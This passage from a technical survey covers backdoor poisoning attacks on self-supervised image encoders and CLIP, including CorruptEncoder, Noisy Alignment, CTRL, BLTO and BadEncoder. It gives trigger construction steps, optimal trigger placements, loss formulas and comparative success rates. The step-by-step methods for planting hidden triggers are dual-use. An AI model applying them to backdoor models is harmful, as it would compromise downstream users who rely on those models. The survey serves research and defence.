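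These numbers are idealised, because ordinary training code randomly chooses a crop's area rather than its side length, varies its shape, and picks the two crops' sizes separately. In Chen, Gui and colleagues' 2025 experiments, each crop covered at least 20% of the image. Under that setting, the smallest square crop in the example would be about 63 pixels on a side, so 50-pixel square crops would never occur.

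The experimental results nevertheless matched the calculation. The attack success rate peaked when the background was twice the size of the object, and the calculated trigger position worked better than random ones. In most experiments, Zhang and colleagues accepted a slightly less effective attack and varied the trigger's position around the centre of the free rectangle to make it harder to detect.

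### Success rates with three reference images

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 encoder with MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100, then trained linear probes for four downstream tasks. The tasks used the same 100 classes as the encoder's training data, 100 other ImageNet classes, Pets (cat and dog breeds), and Flowers. Each task had one target class, and each figure in the table is an average over three trials. CTRL is the attack by Li and colleagues, which adds a faint pattern to the whole image.

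| Downstream task | Target class | SSL-Backdoor | CTRL | PoisonedEncoder | CorruptEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, same 100 classes | Greater Swiss Mountain Dog | 5.5% | 28.8% | 76.7% | 96.2% |
| ImageNet, 100 other classes | African Hunting Dog | 14.3% | 20.5% | 53.2% | 89.9% |
| Pets | Havanese | 4.6% | 35.4% | 45.8% | 72.1% |
| Flowers | Lotus | 1.0% | 18.0% | 44.4% | 89.0% |

With a clean encoder, the rate was 1.5% or less on every task. All four attacks used a poisoning ratio of 0.5%, but SSL-Backdoor and CTRL had 650 images of the target class, while PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder had three. The backdoor barely changed ordinary accuracy, which went from 60.8% to 61.2% on the 100 other ImageNet classes and from 70.8% to 69.7% on Flowers.

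The gap between the two composite attacks depends heavily on the target class. With Rottweiler as the target, PoisonedEncoder's success rate was 7.3% and CorruptEncoder's was 90.6%. With Komondor, a breed with a long corded coat, the rates were 61.0% and 99.4%. Zhang and colleagues attribute PoisonedEncoder's instability to the repeated backgrounds. That explanation is plausible for an attack with three reference images, but it explains little about Liu and colleagues' own backdoor version, which used 50.

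An attacker doesn't need to know the full list of classes in the downstream task, only that the target class is among them. Zhang and colleagues tested one poisoned encoder on three sets of ImageNet classes that all included the target, and the attack success rates were 89.9%, 91.6% and 90.1%. The encoder's training data also mattered little. The attack succeeded 93.4% of the time on encoders trained on MSCOCO, whose pictures often show several objects, and 93.2% of the time on encoders trained on SUN397, a dataset of places.

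The attack depends on the downstream classifier recognising the attacker's three objects. Training pulls the representations of the trigger and a cut-out dog towards each other, so the cut-out's representation may drift away from those of other dogs of its breed. A classifier might then assign both the cut-out and the triggered images to some other class.

The CorruptEncoder+ version counters this drift. The attacker collects a few more images of the target class and makes a second kind of composite, in which a reference image sits next to one of the additional images. Training on these composites keeps the reference images close to the rest of their class. The attacker still uses 650 poisoned images in total, of which 130 are of the second kind.

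On Pets, where CorruptEncoder was weakest, one additional image raised the success rate from 72.1% to 79.7%, five raised it to 93.6%, and ten raised it to 97.9%. The share of the new composites also matters, since each one replaces an image that carries the trigger. With five additional images, using 260 composites instead of 130 raised the rate only slightly, to 94.3%, and using 390 lowered it to 88.4%. On the 100 other ImageNet classes, CorruptEncoder+ reached 97.8%.

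### Why separate crops fail in SSL-Backdoor and work in composites

CorruptEncoder relies on pairs in which only one view contains the trigger, but Saha and colleagues had found such pairs almost useless in their one-view control. A simple model that Li and colleagues use to explain their own attack reconciles the two results.

In this model, the embedding of a patched image is a mixture, f(x\*) = (1 − α) f(x) + α f(r). Here f(x) is the embedding of the clean image, f(r) is the embedding of the trigger, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the encoder gives the trigger. Li and colleagues say that this holds approximately for encoders that mix inputs linearly. When both views contain the trigger, their similarity works out as

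$$(1-\alpha)^2 A + \alpha^2 B + \alpha(1-\alpha)\,C$$

With a plus sign marking the second view, A is the similarity between f(x) and f(x⁺), and B is the similarity between f(r) and f(r⁺). C adds up the two cross similarities, each between the dog in one view and the patch in the other. The first term grows when the encoder matches the two views of the dog, and the second when it matches the two copies of the patch. The last term plants the backdoor, because it grows only when the patch and the dog get similar embeddings.

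In the one-view control of Saha and colleagues, the second view is the same dog without the patch, and the similarity becomes

$$(1-\alpha) f(x)^\top f(x^+) + \alpha f(r)^\top f(x^+)$$

When an encoder already recognises the dog in both views, f(x)ᵀf(x⁺) is close to 1. The encoder can then maximise the whole expression by setting α to 0, which means ignoring the patch. Training therefore puts little pressure on it to learn anything about the patch, which fits the near-failure of the control.

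In a CorruptEncoder composite, the first view shows the object *o* and the second shows the trigger on a random scene *b*. Their similarity is

$$(1-\alpha) f(o)^\top f(b) + \alpha f(o)^\top f(r)$$

If the encoder ignores the trigger, it can only match the dog to the background, say a railway platform, and the background changes from one composite to the next. The encoder cannot make dogs resemble every scene without harming everything else it has to learn, so it does better by giving the trigger more weight and moving the trigger's representation towards the dog's.

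A crop pair with the trigger in only one crop can therefore plant a backdoor when the two crops have nothing in common, but hardly does so when they share the object. In the ordinary SSL-Backdoor attack, many pairs contain the patch in both views. The second term of the first formula then rewards the encoder for representing the patch, and the last term can link the patch to the dog.

Nobody has tested this reconciliation directly, for example by showing part of the object beside the trigger in a composite and gradually increasing that part. The closest evidence is an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues changed the training. They forced the two crops to lie close together, which stops them from separating the object and the trigger, and CorruptEncoder's success rate fell from 89.9% to 0.9%.

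### Suppressing the rest of the triggered picture

Poisoned composites teach the encoder to link the trigger to the target class, but a triggered test image still has other content, such as a panda. Chen, Gui and colleagues blame this content for failed attacks. Their method, Noisy Alignment, builds composites meant to make the encoder discard it.

Their argument starts from the attack in which the attacker controls the training and directly matches patched images to reference images. Let *u* be the embedding of a reference image, scaled to length 1, and *v* the embedding of a patched image. One can split *v* into a part that points along *u*, with length *a*, and a remainder v⊥ at right angles to it. The cosine similarity of the two embeddings is then

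$$\cos(v,u) = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + \lVert v_\perp \rVert^2}}$$

Training can raise this similarity by increasing *a* or by shrinking the remainder, v⊥. Suppose that *a* is 0.6 and the length of v⊥ is 0.8, so the similarity is 0.6. Shrinking v⊥ to 0.2 raises the similarity to about 0.95. With v⊥ unchanged, *a* would have to grow to 2.4 to have the same effect. Because v⊥ holds the features the encoder has extracted from the picture other than those of the target class, direct matching trains the encoder to discard the panda's features whenever the trigger is present. Chen, Gui and colleagues measured the spread of patched-image embeddings during direct matching and found that it collapsed in the directions at right angles to *u*.

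A poisoner can exploit random cropping by pasting the trigger onto an unrelated photograph, such as one of a panda, and placing it beside a reference image, such as one of a Rottweiler. When one crop falls in each half, training treats the triggered panda and the Rottweiler as two views of the same image. To make such pairs as frequent as possible, Chen, Gui and colleagues extend Zhang and colleagues' calculation. They maximise the probability that one crop contains the whole trigger and stays inside the unrelated photograph, that the other stays inside the reference image, and that the two don't overlap.

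The best layout puts two equal-sized pictures edge to edge, with the trigger in the centre of the unrelated one. For 100×100-pixel pictures and a 40-pixel trigger, this gives a 200×100 image with the trigger at (130, 30), the same coordinates as in the CorruptEncoder example. The two attacks therefore differ mainly in what fills the halves. CorruptEncoder uses a cut-out object and a scene, while Noisy Alignment uses a whole reference image and a photograph with its own content.

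Noisy Alignment is even closer to the backdoor version of PoisonedEncoder from 2022, which also joins a triggered image of another class to a reference image in four arrangements. Noisy Alignment adds an explanation of why this works and a calculated position for the trigger. It does not include PoisonedEncoder in its comparisons, so how much these changes improve on the 2022 version is unknown.

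The table gives results on ImageNet-100 at a poisoning ratio of 0.5%. In the last column, the attacker controls the training, which indicates how much room for improvement is left.

| Training method | SSL-Backdoor | CorruptEncoder+ | Noisy Alignment | Direct matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 50.9% | 55.1% | 84.8% | 97.3% |
| BYOL | 70.2% | 20.4% | 71.4% | 98.5% |
| SimSiam | 51.2% | 26.1% | 97.1% | 96.1% |
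| SimCLR | 33.9% | 42.1% | 64.8% | 97.7% |

Noisy Alignment is the strongest of the three poisoning attacks with every method. Its lead ranges from almost 46 points with SimSiam to about one point with BYOL, where SSL-Backdoor, the simplest attack, does nearly as well. On CIFAR-10, Noisy Alignment reaches 72.6% to 85.6% and beats SSL-Backdoor with every method.

Chen, Gui and colleagues used the original reference images but got much lower figures for CorruptEncoder+ than Zhang and colleagues reported. With BYOL and SimSiam, CorruptEncoder+ also did far worse than SSL-Backdoor, an attack it was designed to beat.

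Longer training may be part of the reason. Chen, Gui and colleagues trained for 300 passes over the data, compared with 200 for Zhang and colleagues, and reported the final success rate rather than the peak. When they tracked CorruptEncoder during training with MoCo v2 and BYOL, its success rate reached 60% to 80% within the first 50 to 100 passes and then often declined. They suspect that later training, which spreads embeddings more evenly, weakens the link between the trigger and the reference images.

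The ranking of these attacks is therefore less certain than either paper suggests. In each comparison, the newest attack comes first, and its designers also ran the competing attacks. Both papers' results still show that composites can reach high success rates with 0.5% poisoned images under at least some training settings.

The attacks also need different amounts of material. To make about 650 poisoned images for Noisy Alignment on ImageNet-100, the attacker collected the same number of reference images and the same number of unrelated images. This is similar to the effort SSL-Backdoor requires, but far more than for CorruptEncoder, which needs three images, or CorruptEncoder+, which needs eight when it uses five additional images. On CIFAR-10, with 2,500 poisoned images, the success rate of Noisy Alignment stopped improving at around 1,000 reference images and 200 unrelated ones.

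The reference images don't have to come from the encoder's training data, though it helps if they resemble it. For MoCo v2 trained on ImageNet-100, the attack success rate was 77.1% with reference images from other ImageNet classes, 59.0% with images from STL-10, and 42.9% with images from CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images was also low, at 52.2%, so the attack seems to work less well when the reference images come from a dataset that the encoder represents poorly.

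### When captions supply the link

Training a model such as CLIP pulls each image's embedding towards that of its caption, so the attacker doesn't need two crops to fall in the right places. Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis showed this in 2021 by pasting a trigger onto various images and giving each a caption that named the target class, such as "a photo of a dog". Training then pulls the trigger's embedding towards that of the phrase, which is already close to the embeddings of dog pictures.

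The last step fails if the model has seen too few pictures of the class paired with its name. Zhang and colleagues extended CorruptEncoder to cover this case. Half of their poisoned pairs follow the 2021 method, with a trigger on a random background and a caption that names the class. The other half show the reference object on a random background with the same kind of caption, which teaches the model what the name refers to. The captions then connect the trigger to the object, although no image contains both.

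They trained CLIP on 500,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions with 500 poisoned pairs (0.1%), and then trained a linear probe on the image encoder for 100 ImageNet classes.

| Target class | Clean encoder | Carlini and Terzis | CorruptEncoder with captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street sign | 1.0% | 94.0% | 97.7% |
| Ski mask | 1.4% | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| Rottweiler | 1.7% | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Komondor | 0.3% | 0.0% | 60.9% |
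| Lorikeet | 1.9% | 0.1% | 89.0% |

The two attacks work almost equally well for street signs and ski masks. The 2021 attack had no effect for the dog breeds and the lorikeet, a kind of parrot, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the small number of captioned pictures of these classes in the training data. Their training set was tiny by current standards, and a collection of hundreds of millions of image-caption pairs would contain many more correctly captioned Rottweilers, so the extension probably matters most for rare or specialised classes.

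In 2025, Chen, Gui and colleagues tested which images an attacker should pair with captions that name the target class. They poisoned 250 of 50,000 image-caption pairs from the same source and trained CLIP from scratch. The attack success rate was 87.1% when they pasted the trigger onto images of the target class and 100% when they pasted it onto unrelated images. This fits their explanation for images without captions, since the unrelated content varies and only the trigger reliably appears with the caption.

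The attack also worked on models already trained on clean data. Fine-tuning on poisoned pairs gave a success rate of 100% for a published CLIP model and 99% for SigLIP, a similar model with a different training loss. A third model, trained from scratch for 50 passes over the data, classified only 16.2% of ordinary images correctly but still had a success rate of 93.1%.

An attacker who posts images online may not know whether the victim will train with captions. Chen, Gui and colleagues therefore also added poisoned images designed for caption-free training to CLIP's data. The Noisy Alignment composites reached 91.3%, while the simple patched images of SSL-Backdoor reached 99.9%. The composites' careful layout, which gave them an advantage in caption-free training, did not help here.

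## Triggers spread over the whole image to survive augmentation

Composite images work around random cropping by placing the trigger where crops are likely to include it. An attacker can also spread the trigger over the whole image, so that every crop contains part of it. If the pattern is faint enough, a person looking through the training data will not notice it.

### What augmentation does to a patch

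A random crop often misses a patch trigger, especially one in a corner. In a 32×32-pixel CIFAR-10 image, a crop of 16×16 pixels, or a quarter of the image, can be in 17 × 17 = 289 positions. If a 5×5 patch is in the middle of the image, 144 of these positions contain all of it, so both views contain it about a quarter of the time. If the patch is in the lower right corner, only one position does. Li and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 fit this. A patch in that corner had an attack success rate of 10.5% to 11.2%, where chance is 10%, while a patch at random positions reached 33.2% to 53.1%.

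Cropping cannot remove a pattern that repeats across the whole image, but other steps in augmentation can still alter it. Training code enlarges each crop to the original size, so a 16-pixel crop of a 32-pixel image doubles the spacing of the pattern. Random conversion to grey removes patterns made only of colour differences, and blurring smooths away fine detail. How well such a trigger survives therefore depends on the victim's training recipe.

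### How CTRL builds its trigger

CTRL, the attack by Li and colleagues, hides its pattern in an image's colours.

1. The attacker converts the image from red, green and blue to one brightness channel (Y) and two colour channels (Cb and Cr). The attacker changes only Cb and Cr, because people notice small changes of colour much less than changes of brightness.
2. The attacker divides each colour channel into blocks and applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a block as a sum of wave patterns.
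3. The attacker adds a fixed amount, the magnitude, to the strength of a few chosen waves.
4. The attacker reverses the transform, joins the blocks and converts the image back to red, green and blue.

For a block of N×N pixels with colour values c(i, j), the transform computes

$$C(u,v) = k_u k_v \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\sum_{j=0}^{N-1} c(i,j)\cos\frac{(2i+1)u\pi}{2N}\cos\frac{(2j+1)v\pi}{2N}$$

where k_u and k_v are scaling constants. C(u, v) is the strength of a wave with u half-cycles down the block and v across it. Li and colleagues change the frequencies 15 and 31. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025), which reran the attack, gives 32 pixels as the recommended block size. At that size, frequency 31 changes sign at almost every pixel and frequency 15 at about every second one.

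The default magnitude for the training images is 50. With the usual scaling, adding 50 to one coefficient of a 32×32 block changes a colour value by at most 50 × 2/32, or about 3 steps on a scale of 256. The attacker adds the pattern to randomly chosen images of the target class. At test time the attacker can use a stronger pattern, with a default magnitude of 100, because a triggered test image doesn't have to pass as ordinary training data.

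### The entanglement argument and its weak step

Li and colleagues explain CTRL by modeling the features of a triggered image as the mixture (1 − α)f(x) + αf(r), where α is the weight of the trigger r. The similarity of two triggered views then has a term for the object, a term for the trigger and a cross term that links them.

From this they derive how strong the link must become. Suppose training succeeds, so that the two views have a similarity of at least 1 − ε for some small ε. The object's term cannot exceed (1 − α)² and the trigger's term cannot exceed α², so the cross term has to supply the rest:

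$$\alpha(1-\alpha)\left[f(x)^\top f(r^+) + f(r)^\top f(x^+)\right] \ge 1-\epsilon-(1-\alpha)^2-\alpha^2 = 2\alpha(1-\alpha)-\epsilon$$

The similarity between the trigger and the target class is therefore at least 1 − ε/(2α(1 − α)). At test time the attacker adds the trigger to an image x̃ from another class. The content of that image is, on average, unrelated to the target class, so only the trigger contributes to the similarity:

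$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(\tilde{x}_*)^\top f(x)\right] \ge \alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

With ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.04 at α = 0.1, 0.55 at α = 0.8, and below zero at α = 0.95, so a trigger can be too weak or too strong.

An experiment on CIFAR-10 agrees with that prediction. Li and colleagues embedded 1,000 triggered images and found each one's 100 nearest neighbours among augmented clean images. As they raised the trigger's magnitude, the share of neighbours from the target class rose from 0 to 100% and then fell back to 0. The attack success rate followed the same pattern at higher magnitudes. When they trained an ordinary classifier with labels on the same kind of trigger, the attack success rate rose to about 100% and stayed there.

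In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) plotted the embeddings and found that triggered images formed a cluster separate from the target class under supervised learning but overlapped with it under contrastive learning.

These experiments show that triggered and target-class images end up close together in embedding space, but not that embeddings mix linearly. The original paper claims only that linear mixing holds approximately for some encoders. It cites mixup, which trains classifiers on blends of two images, but the contrastive encoders in the experiments did not train on blends. Chen, Gui and colleagues write a looser version, in which a triggered image's average embedding is the sum of the trigger's embedding, the image's embedding and some residual terms. The plain sum is accurate only when the residual terms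 are small.

The derivation also fails to rescale the mixture. Contrastive losses compare embeddings after scaling them to length 1, but a mixture of two different embeddings of length 1 is shorter than 1. Suppose that α = 0.5 and that the trigger and object embeddings are at right angles, so they aren't entangled. The formula gives a similarity of 0.25 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.5, which seems to leave room for the cross term to grow. But the mixture has a length of only 0.71, and after scaling, the two views have a similarity of 1. This is already the maximum, so the loss doesn't push the trigger and object embeddings together.

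The encoder has a reason to align the trigger with the object if the trigger is stronger in one view than in the other. With α = 0.2 in one view and 0.8 in the other, the scaled similarity is 0.47 when the representations of the trigger and the object are at right angles, and 1 when they coincide. Cropping and colour changes probably create many such pairs. If this is how CTRL works, a trigger that passed through every augmentation unchanged would be a poor choice, although Li and colleagues recommend one that comes close. Nobody appears to have tested this. The argument for composite images avoids this problem because the two views share no object that the encoder could match instead.

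### CTRL's success rates and the figure of 99%

The abstract of the CTRL paper reports a success rate of at least 99% with at most 1% of the training data poisoned. The success rates in its main results are lower. Two later papers reran the attack, and some of their measurements are higher than those main results while others are lower. The first is a 2023 follow-up by the same group. The second is *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which compares CTRL with a new attack. All three papers used a poisoning ratio of 1%.

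| Measurement of CTRL | CIFAR-10: SimCLR | CIFAR-10: BYOL | CIFAR-10: SimSiam | ImageNet-100: SimCLR | ImageNet-100: BYOL | ImageNet-100: SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, original | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% | 20.4% | 37.9% | 39.2% |
| Li and colleagues, follow-up | 98.3% | 61.5% | not tested | 42.4% | 45.1% | not tested |
| Sun and colleagues | 32.2% | 23.9% | 34.8% | 46.6% | 43.2% | 35.6% |

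The 99% success rate comes from CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, and it depends on a much stronger trigger at test time. Li and colleagues kept the trigger's magnitude at 50 in the poisoned training images and raised it in the test images, which increased the success rate from 36% at magnitude 50 to 99% at magnitude 250. The abstract also calls the poisoned images indistinguishable from clean ones, but this describes the training images, whose trigger is five times weaker than the one that produced the 99%. The 36% is uncertain too, since the paper elsewhere gives 67.3% for what appears to be the same setting.

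A poisoning ratio of 1% is 500 images on CIFAR-10, a tenth of the target class, but about 1,300 images on ImageNet-100, which is the whole class. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, a ratio of 0.5% gave a success rate close to 50%.

CTRL's success rate on CIFAR-10 also varied with the encoder, although Li and colleagues describe the attack as insensitive to the encoder's design. It was 85.3% for ResNet-18, 79.8% for MobileNet-V2, 54.8% for SqueezeNet and 38.3% for ShuffleNet-V2.

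Sun and colleagues attribute CTRL's low success rate on CIFAR-10 in their tests to better training. Their SimCLR encoder classified about 90% of ordinary images correctly, compared with about 80% in the original paper, and they expect real victims to prefer the better encoder. This explanation fits CIFAR-10 but not ImageNet-100, where their SimCLR encoder was also far more accurate than the original (71.1% against 42.2%), yet CTRL succeeded more than twice as often on theirs. Li and colleagues had shrunk the ImageNet-100 images to 64×64 pixels, which may account for some of the difference.

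Blur has a clearer effect. The original CTRL experiments used cropping, flipping, colour distortion and random conversion to grey, but not blur. When Sun and colleagues added blur to the victim's augmentations on ImageNet-100, CTRL's success rate fell from 35.6% to 1.0%, which is chance level. CTRL's pattern changes every pixel or two, so even mild blurring can erase it.

### Optimising the trigger against a simulated victim

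Li and colleagues chose CTRL's frequencies by rule of thumb and left open how to find better ones. Sun and colleagues use a computer search to find the trigger in their attack, bi-level trigger optimisation (BLTO). The attacker cannot see the victim's training but can run similar training and adjust the trigger until it survives augmentation.

They argue that fixed triggers have another problem besides cropping. Contrastive training treats two poisoned images as different images even though they share a trigger, so it pushes their embeddings apart and works against the shared feature that the attacker needs.

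BLTO's trigger is a neural network, the generator g_ψ, which takes an image and returns a slightly altered copy. No pixel value may change by more than 8 steps out of 255. The attacker solves two nested problems:

$$\max_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[S\big(f_\theta(t_1(g_\psi(x))),\, f_\theta(t_2(x_r))\big)\right] \quad \text{with} \quad \theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_b}\, L_{CL}(x;\theta)$$

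The inner problem, on the right, trains a stand-in encoder f_θ with a contrastive loss on D_b, a dataset containing the attacker's poisoned images. The outer problem, on the left, adjusts the generator so that this encoder gives a triggered image x and a reference image x_r similar embeddings. S measures the similarity, and t₁ and t₂ are random augmentations, so the trigger has to work after cropping, colour distortion and blur.

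Fully training the encoder after every change to the generator would take far too long, so the attacker alternates between them. In each round, the attacker adds the current trigger to the reference images, trains the encoder on them for a few steps, and then updates the generator for a few steps. The attacker occasionally restarts the encoder from scratch so that the trigger doesn't become specialised to one encoder.

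Sun and colleagues used SimSiam as the stand-in and poisoned 1% of the data. The victim's method did not have to be the same.

| Dataset (target class) | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (truck) | 91.3% | 94.8% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (apple) | 90.4% | 92.1% | 86.2% |
| ImageNet-100 (nautilus) | 96.5% | 99.8% | 98.6% |

Accuracy on ordinary images stayed within about one point of the clean encoders'. Blur did not weaken the attack, which had a 99.1% success rate for SimSiam on ImageNet-100. The trigger also transferred to other networks. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the success rate was between 86.8% and 93.4% for eight convolutional networks. On ImageNet-100, it fell from 96.5% for a ResNet-34 to 82.7% for a small vision transformer, which has a quite different design.

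The attacker needs both to simulate the victim's training and to optimise the generator. Without the simulation, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 72.0% for SimCLR and 60.1% for BYOL but only 17.4% for SimSiam. With the simulation but an unoptimised generator, it was 12% to 13% for all three, close to chance.

In the ImageNet-100 example, the target class was nautilus and the optimised trigger had tentacle-like shapes. Sun and colleagues suggest that the trigger imitates features of the target class. That would help it survive augmentation, but it might also push images towards the nautilus class even without any poisoning. In the same comparison, clean encoders have attack success rates at chance level, about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on the other datasets. These baselines rule this out only if Sun and colleagues measured them with the optimised trigger.

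The poisoning was also heavier than the 1% rate suggests. Sun and colleagues used every training image of the target class as a reference image on CIFAR-100 (500 apples) and ImageNet-100 (1,300 nautiluses), so the victim's encoder was never trained on the target class without the trigger. On CIFAR-10, however, 90% of the truck images stayed clean.

BLTO's sensitivity to the temperature in the contrastive loss is a more serious limit. When Sun and colleagues varied the victim's SimCLR temperature on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate was 81.9% at 0.8, 26.8% at 0.5, 12.2% at 0.2 and 10.2% at 0.1, while ordinary accuracy stayed near 90%. A victim who used 0.1, as in the original SimCLR study, might escape the attack without knowing it. None of these success rates matches the 91.3% in the main comparison, and the difference is hard to reconcile because the paper gives 0.2 as the temperature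 for a closely related SimCLR run.

### Six attacks under one set of conditions

Nearly all of these comparisons come from people who were proposing a new attack. In *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead reran six published poisoning attacks as a first step toward finding out whether a dataset's owner could plant a trigger in it and later use the trigger to prove that somebody had trained on the data.

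The experiments used ResNet-18 encoders trained on CIFAR-10 for 600 epochs with SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and SimSiam. The target class was "truck" and the poisoning ratio was 1%. Two attacks that failed were left out of the later ImageNet-100 experiments.

| Attack | Success rate on CIFAR-10 | Success rate on ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 13% (MoCo v2) to 39% (BYOL) | near chance |
| PoisonedEncoder | about 10%, which is chance | not tested |
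| CTRL | 97.9% (SimCLR), 93.2% (SimSiam), 66% (BYOL), about 10% (MoCo v2) | near chance |
| BLTO | 90.8% to 92.8% | about 10 points lower, with large swings during training |
| CorruptEncoder | about 10% | not tested |
| Noisy Alignment | above 88%, close to 100% for BYOL and SimCLR | close to 100%, but about 85% for MoCo v2 |

BLTO and Noisy Alignment reproduced well with all four training methods. On CIFAR-10, CTRL beat its original paper's results with SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam but failed with MoCo v2. Noisy Alignment's changes to images are easy to see, however. Its poisoned CIFAR-10 images had a structural similarity of 0.12 to the originals, where 1 means identical, compared with about 0.95 for CTRL and BLTO.

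Dai and colleagues attribute the failure of PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder to the clean trucks in the training data. They argue that both attacks assume the target class is absent from that data, and that clean images of the class interfere with the link to the trigger when they are present. For CorruptEncoder, this contradicts an earlier result by Zhang and colleagues, who reported a 96.2% success rate for a dog breed that was among the encoder's training classes. Noisy Alignment, which also uses composites, succeeded on the same CIFAR-10 data, including the clean trucks.

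The small images are another possible cause, because a composite has to fit an object, a trigger and a background into 32×32 pixels. Dai and colleagues did not test CorruptEncoder on ImageNet-100, which the original CorruptEncoder experiments included. The version of PoisonedEncoder they describe has no general trigger, so chance-level results are expected.

The failures on ImageNet-100 came from triggers that were too small or too faint for larger images. Dai and colleagues kept SSL-Backdoor's patch at a fixed size, so it covered far less of a 224×224 image than of a 32×32 one. CTRL's pattern also became much fainter. On LPIPS, a measure of visible difference that is 0 for identical images, CTRL's poisoned images scored 0.093 on CIFAR-10 and 0.00006 on ImageNet-100. An encoder could hardly learn a pattern that weak. CTRL's success rate was near zero in this test, but other groups got 20%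 to 48% on ImageNet-100 at the same poisoning ratio, so the method can work on larger images if the attacker strengthens the trigger.

CTRL's failure on MoCo v2 is harder to explain, but the watermark test gives a clue. To check a suspect model, the dataset's owner feeds it images from many classes, with and without the trigger, and computes the average similarity between outputs within each set. If the model has learned the trigger, the outputs for the triggered images are more similar to one another than those for the clean images, even if a classifier rarely assigns the triggered images to the target class.

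The similarity gap is sensitive enough to detect SSL-Backdoor, even though that attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 was at most 39%. The gap was 0.157 for a SimCLR encoder, compared with at most 0.043 for encoders trained on other data. For CTRL on MoCo v2, the gap was only 0.007, less than the 0.011 for a model trained on STL-10, which contained no trigger. The MoCo v2 encoder therefore seems not to have learned CTRL's pattern at all, rather than learning it without linking it to trucks.

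Dai and colleagues suspect MoCo v2's momentum mechanism, in which a slowly updated copy of the encoder processes one of the views. But the older MoCo has the same mechanism, and the 2023 follow-up to CTRL reported an 89.1% success rate with MoCo on CIFAR-10. MoCo v2 added blur to MoCo's augmentations. If Dai and colleagues kept that blur, it could have erased the pattern before the images reached the encoder, as it did when Sun and colleagues added blur to SimSiam.

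## Fine-tuning a released encoder to match a reference image

When an attacker poisons training data, the trigger has to survive a training run that the attacker cannot see, and a little added blur can erase it. Editing a finished encoder avoids this problem because the attacker runs the training. The best-known attack of this kind is BadEncoder, which Jia and colleagues released in 2021 and presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022. Several later attacks reuse its losses.

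### What the attacker starts with

The attacker has a clean encoder, a shadow dataset, a trigger and at least one reference image from the target class. In the main experiments of Jia and colleagues, the shadow dataset was 50,000 unlabelled images from the encoder's training data. The reference image was a single photograph from the internet, for example of a truck. The trigger was a white 10×10 square in the bottom right corner of a 32×32 image, covering about a tenth of its area. The attacker feeds the triggered images to the encoder whole, so random cropping does not cut out the trigger.

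The attacker must choose the downstream task and target class in advance, because the reference image must come from that class. The attack also works only if the users' classifiers, which the attacker cannot modify, classify the reference image correctly.

### The three losses

Call the clean encoder *f* and the copy that the attacker modifies *f′*. For a single target class with trigger *e*, reference images x₁ to x_r and shadow dataset D, the losses are

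$$L_0 = -\frac{1}{r\,|D|}\sum_{j=1}^{r}\sum_{x\in D} s\big(f'(x\oplus e),\, f'(x_j)\big)$$

$$L_1 = -\frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r} s\big(f'(x_j),\, f(x_j)\big)$$

$$L_2 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} s\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big)$$

Here x ⊕ e is the image x with the trigger added, and s is cosine similarity. The attacker minimises L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂. Both weights are 1 by default, so the lowest possible total is −3.

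L₀ plants the backdoor by pulling the embeddings of triggered images and reference images together. Both embeddings come from *f′*, so fine-tuning can reduce this loss by moving either one. Suppose a truck photograph and a triggered bird image have embeddings at right angles in the clean encoder. If fine-tuning moves both to the midpoint between them, L₀ reaches its minimum of −1, but the truck photograph's new embedding has a similarity of 0.71 to its old one. Its embedding may now be farther from those of other trucks, and a downstream classifier may no longer recognise it.

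L₁ prevents this by keeping each reference image's embedding close to its original one. In the example, L₀ + L₁ is −1.71 if the bird and reference embeddings meet halfway and −2 if only the bird's embedding moves.

An encoder that gave every image the truck photograph's old embedding would minimise both of these losses but be useless. L₂ prevents this by making *f′* reproduce the clean encoder's embeddings for ordinary shadow images. It needs no labels, because the clean encoder's embeddings are the targets.

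### The training loop

1. The attacker copies the clean encoder to get *f′* and keeps the original unchanged for comparison.
2. The attacker draws a batch of 256 shadow images and makes a triggered copy of each.
3. The attacker computes the embeddings that the three losses need and moves the weights of *f′* a small step in the direction that lowers the total.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the encoder has seen the whole shadow dataset 200 times, which takes about 39,000 steps.

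In L₁, Jia and colleagues give *f′* a randomly altered version of the reference image at each step, which probably helps keep similar pictures in place too. They also freeze the encoder's batch normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal signals using averages over the data, because the triggered images could otherwise distort those averages.

### Results on encoders trained on CIFAR-10 and STL-10

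Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-18 encoders with SimCLR, edited them, and then trained a downstream classifier with two hidden layers on the frozen embeddings. The baseline is again a classifier built on the clean encoder.

| Encoder trained on | Downstream task | Baseline | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Backdoored accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 2.8% | 98.6% | 81.8% | 82.3% |
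| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 37.5% | 99.1% | 58.5% | 69.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 10.4% | 99.7% | 76.1% | 76.2% |
| STL-10 | GTSRB | 1.7% | 95.0% | 76.1% | 76.6% |
| STL-10 | SVHN | 46.1% | 97.6% | 55.4% | 65.6% |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | 12.3% | 98.5% | 86.8% | 86.6% |

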